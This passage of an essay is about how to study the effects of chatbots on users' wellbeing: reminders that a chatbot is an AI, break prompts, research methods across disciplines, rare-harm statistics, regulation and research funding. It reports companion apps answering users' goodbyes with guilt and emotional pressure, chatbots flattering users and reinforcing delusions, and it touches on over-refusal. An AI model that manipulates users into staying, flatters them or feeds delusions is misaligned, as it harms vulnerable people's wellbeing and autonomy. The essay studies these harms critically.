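A reminder that the chatbot is an AI can correct users who think it is human, but most users already know that it is a machine. The reminder may also do little for the people who most need correcting. One user in the delusional chat logs believed that the chatbot was a conscious version of a fictional character. The reminder doesn't contradict that belief, because the supposed conscious being is an AI.

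In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labeling a reply as AI-generated lowered people's trust in it but made little difference to how much its flattery swayed them. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore change how they describe a chatbot without changing its effect on them.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI might change how comforted they feel. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they knew an AI had written the message. Making a chatbot less appealing could be good for a user who is turning to it instead of her friends, but if she has no friends to turn to, the reminder might take away some comfort without replacing it.

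Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding isolated people their only source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone, perhaps when they are most distressed. These people often confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge or gossip. The argument draws on related research rather than a trial of the reminders, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how often it occurs.

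The danger is plausible enough that it should affect when notices appear. A notice at the start of a conversation seems unlikely to hurt anyone, but one that interrupts a confession could feel like a rejection. Researchers could randomly vary the timing, then ask people the next day how lonely they felt and whether they had spoken to anyone. They should report the results for isolated users separately, because harm to a small group might not show up in an average if everyone else benefits slightly.

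Developers can also change what the chatbot writes. A pop-up that says the chatbot is not human is a weak remedy if the chatbot's next reply says it missed the user. Training the chatbot not to make such claims removes the contradiction, and developers can use a detector like Microsoft's to check whether the training worked.

### Prompts to take a break

Break prompts have a longer history in gambling. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, pooled earlier studies and found moderate effects on how people gambled and how they thought about it. This is encouraging, but a pause reminds gamblers that they are losing money, and people enjoying a conversation with a chatbot have no such obvious reason to stop.

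The chatbot's own replies can also undermine a break reminder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints of something left unsaid. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people talking up to 14 times as much after the goodbye. ChatGPT's reply to the institute's testers, "You don't have to stop talking to me," was much milder, but it also encourages the user to keep talking. Companies that show break reminders should therefore also test how their models respond when a user decides to take a break.

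Even if a prompt to take a break reliably shortens conversations, it would improve wellbeing only if long conversations are part of the problem. The OpenAI and MIT trial couldn't establish whether they are, because lonely people may talk for longer. The value of a break also depends on what the user is doing. A break probably does some good for a teenager who has put off going to bed, but if a teenager has just begun to describe an assault, it would be better to delay the prompt until they have reached someone who can help.

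## Which disciplines should study the users of AI

A software engineer can make a chatbot suggest a break after an hour, but few engineers have learned how to find out whether the break helped a lonely teenager. People in AI safety have asked other disciplines for help since at least 2017, though at first for a different reason.

### How the reason changed

In 2017, guides for people who wanted to work on AI safety mostly recommended mathematics and computer science. Kaj Sotala, in *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety* (2017), called for more people with a background in psychology. Sotala thought they could help persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously, estimate how quickly an AI might become an expert, and define the human values that an AI should follow. They might also find out how people keep their goals when their picture of the world changes, which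 an AI would need to do too. For example, an AI built to make diamonds must still recognise a diamond after it learns that diamonds consist of protons and neutrons.

None of this concerned the people who would use AI. Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, replied that most people would do better to learn machine learning. But he added that the more people work on a problem with the same tools, the more worthwhile it becomes for others to learn different ones.

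Two years later, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made a more specific request in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Developers were planning to train AI on people's judgements, but people judge badly when they are biased, tired or lack the relevant knowledge. One proposed remedy was "debate", in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Irving and Askell hoped that honest arguments would usually win, but feared that a biased judge might reward convincing falsehoods.

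AI systems could not yet debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge. In an informal trial, two people who understood quantum computing argued about how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain problem, and one of them was lying. Everyone who judged the debate identified the liar. When Irving and Askell announced their paper, they said OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to run more such experiments.

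Irving and Askell saw one advantage over ordinary social science in being able to train poor judges or drop them from the experiment. Researchers who study users can't do this, because someone who believes whatever a chatbot says makes a bad judge but is the kind of user they most need to study.

Carter Allen's *A research agenda for psychology and AI*, a project from a 2024 course on AI alignment, dealt somewhat more directly with users. Allen wanted psychologists to predict how the public would react to AI and to improve forecasts of AI progress, but also listed questions about how far people would defer to AI advisers on facts and moral decisions.

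In *Keeping Humans Safe in the AI Era*, a keynote for the American Psychological Association, the psychologist Alison Cerezo argues that chatbots respond to distress and influence decisions, so evaluators need clinical judgement and knowledge of different cultures as well as tests of accuracy. Cerezo is chief science officer of mpathic, which sells clinicians' help to AI developers, according to her speaker page for the technology show CES. Her company would benefit if developers took her advice, though the advice may still be good.

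The older and newer reasons overlap in the case of flattery, because people's ratings encourage it and it then affects their judgement.

### Psychology, psychiatry and epidemiology

Psychologists can test whether a chatbot changes how people feel or behave, mainly through randomised experiments. In one, new students became less lonely by texting another student but not by texting a chatbot. Psychologists also know how to build a questionnaire that measures what it is meant to. They write more questions than they need, keep those that people answer consistently, and check that the scores stay fairly stable over a few weeks and match what people do.

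OpenAI and MIT had to borrow the questions about dependence for their trial. But Danilo Garcia and colleagues have worked on a scale for one-sided relationships with AI companions, according to a list of posters from the Association for Psychological Science. A useful scale would have to distinguish people who are fond of their chatbot from people who cancel dinner to talk to it.

Psychiatrists see people who are too ill to fill in an online survey. They can establish whether someone is psychotic or merely has odd opinions, and when the symptoms began. A single case can't show that a chatbot caused an illness, but it can prompt others to look for more. Medicine has a system for collecting such reports. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, so that doctors could report suspected side effects. A similar scheme for chatbots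 could record the model, the hours of use and the patient's earlier illnesses.

Reports like these don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people used the same chatbot without trouble. Epidemiologists can supply the missing comparison with a cohort study. They might follow 5,000 people with bipolar disorder and see whether those who start using a chatbot late at night have more episodes of mania than the rest. The night-time users might have slept badly anyway, so they would need to record sleep before the chatbot use began.

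### Human factors and human-computer interaction

Specialists in human factors study how people work with machines, often in cockpits and control rooms. They can help explain when people stop checking a system that is usually right. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of them a computer aid that occasionally failed. Students with the aid missed events that it didn't flag, even though the instruments showed these events, while students without the aid caught most of them.

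Researchers could use the same method with chatbots by planting errors at chosen points and recording who notices. But the students had accurate instruments to check against, while someone asking a chatbot about a rash has nothing comparable. A warning that works on trained pilots may therefore not help that person.

Researchers in human-computer interaction build different versions of a product and compare how people use them, as in Google's trial of five symptom checkers. They can also test a design before anyone has built it, using a "Wizard of Oz" study in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. For instance, before training a model to encourage lonely users to ring a particular friend, a team could have someone type those replies and see whether participants make the call.

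### Sociology, anthropology and economics

An experiment on individuals can miss why a family started using a chatbot and what it replaced. For *It's Complicated* (2014), the technology scholar danah boyd spent years interviewing American teenagers about social media. She found that many used it because worried parents and busy schedules left them few chances to meet friends in person. If teenagers talk to chatbots for similar reasons, limiting their use might leave them with nobody to talk to.

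Anthropologists can also find out whether people in different places mean the same thing by the same words. In the 1980s, Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, studied patients in Hunan who had been diagnosed with neurasthenia and complained of headaches, weakness and poor sleep. Most also met American criteria for depression. A chatbot that checks for phrases such as "I feel hopeless" might offer patients like these only advice about headaches. Fieldwork is slow and covers few people, so it can't establish how common a pattern is, but survey teams can use it to decide what to ask.

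Economists study what companies gain from holding users' attention. Suppose each message costs a company half a cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves it with $19.50 if she sends 100 messages and $10 if she sends 2,000, so the company would rather she used it less, as long as she didn't cancel. If a free user sees advertisements worth one cent per message, he leaves the company with 50 cents after 100 messages and $10 after 2,000, so it gains from every extra message. The real figures are secret, but the question has become more pressing because OpenAI announced, weeks before September 2026, that it would let advertisers into ChatGPT across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

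Economists also have ways of testing whether people use a product more than is good for them. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier and used it less after the payments stopped. Such results are a better guide to people's interests than how many hours they choose to spend on a product.

### Philosophy and law

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle how a developer may respond to them. If a widow knows her companion chatbot is a program, sees her friends less because of it and prefers it that way, someone has to decide whether to interfere. Philosophers have long argued about such cases. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allows a passer-by to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the danger and is in his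 right mind, Mill would leave the choice to him.

Mill's test gives developers a reason to treat a warning differently from a ban, and a sane adult differently from someone who is manic or 13 years old. But it is hard to apply if the chatbot has gradually changed what the widow wants. Philosophers can clarify which changes count as a loss of autonomy, and psychologists can then look for those changes.

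Lawyers ask what a company owed its users, whether it fell short and whether that caused the harm. Unlike university researchers, they can ask a court to order a company to hand over internal documents. Legislators can also impose duties before anyone has sued. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and submit to independent audits, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Fines for noncompliance can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

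The law requires an assessment but can't improve the evidence. An auditor who wants to know whether ChatGPT harms lonely teenagers will depend on existing studies from other disciplines.

### Why rare harms need several methods

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a trial of 981 people, the size of the one by OpenAI and MIT, we would expect

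981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.69

such people in any one week. The probability of seeing none at all is

(1 − 0.0007)^981 ≈ 50%

So a trial of this size could easily report no cases even if the users were typical. To have a 95% chance of at least one, researchers need enough people, n, to bring the probability of none down to 5%:

(1 − 0.0007)^n = 0.05

This gives n ≈ 4,280. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer. In practice the number would be larger, since people who are becoming psychotic are probably less likely to join a study and more likely to leave it.

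Researchers would learn almost nothing about the cause from one case. If heavy use of a chatbot doubled the risk of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes. It would also have to assign half of the participants to heavy use, which may make people psychotic.

Epidemiologists avoid both problems by starting from people who are already ill. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of hospital patients with and without lung cancer, instead of waiting for thousands of smokers to develop it. The same "case-control" design would work for chatbots. If 10% of ordinary users are heavy users and heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis, about 290 patients and 290 similar people without psychosis would be enough. On average, the researchers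 would find this:

| | Patients with psychosis | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 53 | 29 |
| Lighter users | 237 | 261 |

The odds of heavy use are 53/237 among the patients and 29/261 in the comparison group, and the first is about twice the second.

This design is much cheaper but easier to get wrong. People may talk to a chatbot all night because they are becoming ill, which would produce the same table as if the chatbot had made them ill. Patients may also remember their chatbot use better than healthy people do, because they have been searching for an explanation. The researchers would therefore need chat records from before the first symptoms, and a psychiatrist to judge when the symptoms began.

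A randomised trial could then test whether late-night chatbot use reduces sleep, which is one step in the suspected chain. Loss of sleep can set off mania in people who are prone to it, and far more than 0.07% of users sleep badly. Researchers could randomly give some people a chatbot that closes at midnight and compare how long each group sleeps. If the trial found that late conversations reduce sleep, and the case-control study found that heavy use came before the illness, the two findings together would make a much stronger case than either alone. Interviews with patients' families might reveal events that neither study had recorded, such as a flatmate moving out the month before.

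### Retired models and private records

Chatbots change faster than researchers publish, so a company can reply that a study tested an old model. The Oxford experiment on medical advice, for example, came out about 16 months after its last conversations, in the same month that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Irving and Askell anticipated a version of this problem and argued that knowledge of people would remain useful because "the algorithms may change; humans will not." They were partly right. The finding that people trust a flattering adviser will probably still hold after a finding about GPT-4o's error rate has gone out of date. Researchers can therefore make their findings last longer by varying a feature of the chatbot, such as warmth, instead of comparing brands. Kirk and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and keep.

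Getting data is a harder problem, because companies hold almost all the conversations. Some researchers ask users for them. Moore and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who had suffered delusions. WildChat, a dataset published in 2024, contains a million conversations from people who were given free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record their chats. But people who agree to be recorded probably confide less, and people who donate their logs after a disaster are not typical users.

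The Digital Services Act may give researchers better access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that from January 2027, researchers vetted by regulators can ask OpenAI for data to study systemic risks and to check whether its countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which will include few private conversations. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

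It is unclear whether the law will cover the conversations that matter most here. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but a man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers could learn very little about how ChatGPT comforts people, even if they learn a lot about how it cites newspapers.

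### Who pays for the research

AI companies have begun to pay outsiders to study wellbeing. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on mental health, with a preference for teams that combined technical researchers with clinicians or people who had experienced mental illness. There is no shortage of willing researchers, since OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025).

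A second programme offers up to $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) invites proposals from psychology, public health, sociology, anthropology and several other fields. One criterion is whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies.

The other terms give OpenAI a good deal of influence. A panel of its staff and advisers chooses the projects, and may prefer those that involve ChatGPT. Reviewers also consider how well a project complements the company's internal research. Researchers must give OpenAI an update in early 2027, which may include early results, and a final report, but they don't have to publish anything. OpenAI strongly encourages publication, and most academics want to publish, but a team that hopes for a second grant might take longer to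 write up unfavorable results.

SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) objects mainly to the timing of OpenAI's research grants. OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, opened grant applications three weeks later and promised decisions by 13 November. By the time anyone has a grant, teenagers everywhere will have had the product for months. Researchers can no longer measure how teenagers were doing just before the release, or compare countries with and without the product. If OpenAI had funded the research first and then released the product in a few regions at a time, both comparisons would have been possible with little extra effort.

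Anthropic is also offering $5 million and access to its models. It promises that recipients will work fully independently and publish what they build for any developer to use. These are better terms, but the money is only for tests that score chatbots.

Companies could fund research without controlling it by letting someone else choose the projects. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, and said that it would not influence the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund supports research on controlling advanced AI, in fields that include economics and cognitive science. A government could run a similar fund for research on users.

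Companies also bring in outsiders as advisers or fellows. OpenAI appointed an eight-member expert council on wellbeing in October 2025, and more than 80 clinicians helped write its MentalHealthBench. These experts can catch mistakes before a release, but the company decides whether to follow their advice. OpenAI's safety fellowship is open to social scientists and pays a stipend but gives fellows no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows can therefore test how a model replies to invented users, but can't look up what happened to real ones.

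### Vulnerable people and distant countries

The people most at risk are also the hardest to study ethically. A researcher can't assign someone with a history of psychosis to use a flattering chatbot for a month. Many studies exclude such people, which protects them from harm the study might cause, but they can still use ChatGPT at home.

Researchers can make trials safer by testing a change they expect to help, such as a chatbot that notices sleeplessness, against the version patients already use. They can also ask heavy users to cut down, and appoint independent clinicians to stop the trial if one group starts to do badly. OpenAI requires anyone who involves teenagers to explain how they will get consent, protect private data and respond if a participant reveals that he is in danger. Responding can affect the results, because a researcher who steps in to help changes the outcome she is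 measuring. She should step in anyway and report that she did.

Most experiments on users have taken place in the United States, Britain and Canada. The hospital trial in China and the small study of medical chatbots in urban India are exceptions. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* warns that slang, coded terms, crisis services and cultural norms vary by region and can change what a user writes and what a good reply would be. For example, advice to tell a parent may be sound for some girls but dangerous for those whose families would punish them.

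Grants for the teen programme can go to researchers in any country, and OpenAI may favour underrepresented regions. But it also gives priority to countries where many people use AI, and it accepts applications only in English. A psychologist in rural Indonesia would find it harder to get a grant than one in London, though she might be able to tell OpenAI more that it doesn't already know.

### Whether it would slow useful products or import weak findings

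Some developers will reasonably worry that psychological trials would delay the release of better models. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. If OpenAI had held back an improved model for a year while psychologists ran a trial, users would have spent that year with a worse one.

Genevieve Bartuski, a psychologist who advises companies and investors, thinks developers of mental health products should slow down. She argues in TechRadar's *‘I do not believe AI should do therapy’* that advice which suits one person can harm another, so moving fast puts users at risk. She still thinks AI might temporarily fill gaps in care, for instance for older people.

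Developers can often gather evidence without delaying a release by asking users about their sleep and friendships during the randomised comparisons they already run beforehand. A delay makes more sense for a new product aimed at teenagers or isolated people, because it may not be replacing a worse version. Researchers should also consider the harm done by too much caution. Anthropic asks for tests that penalise a chatbot for refusing reasonable requests as well as for giving harmful replies.

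The complaint about weak findings is more serious. In 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in a psychology journal, describes the discipline's history of weak theory and neglect of formal and computational skills, and warns that AI hype could worsen these problems. Bartuski herself tells TechRadar that a study found critical thinking diminishes as people use AI more, but most early studies of lost skills were one-off surveys.

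Psychologists have also done much to expose these problems, including in research on AI. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that the claim that AI provides more empathy than people do rests on experiments in which models responded to short emotional passages. A single reply is very different from three months of evening conversations. Researchers can guard against weak findings by recruiting enough people, publishing their plan before they collect data, and having a second team repeat any result that a company intends to act on.

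Developers who ignored psychology would still make psychological assumptions. For example, a developer who rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings assumes that people approve of what is good for them, at least on average.
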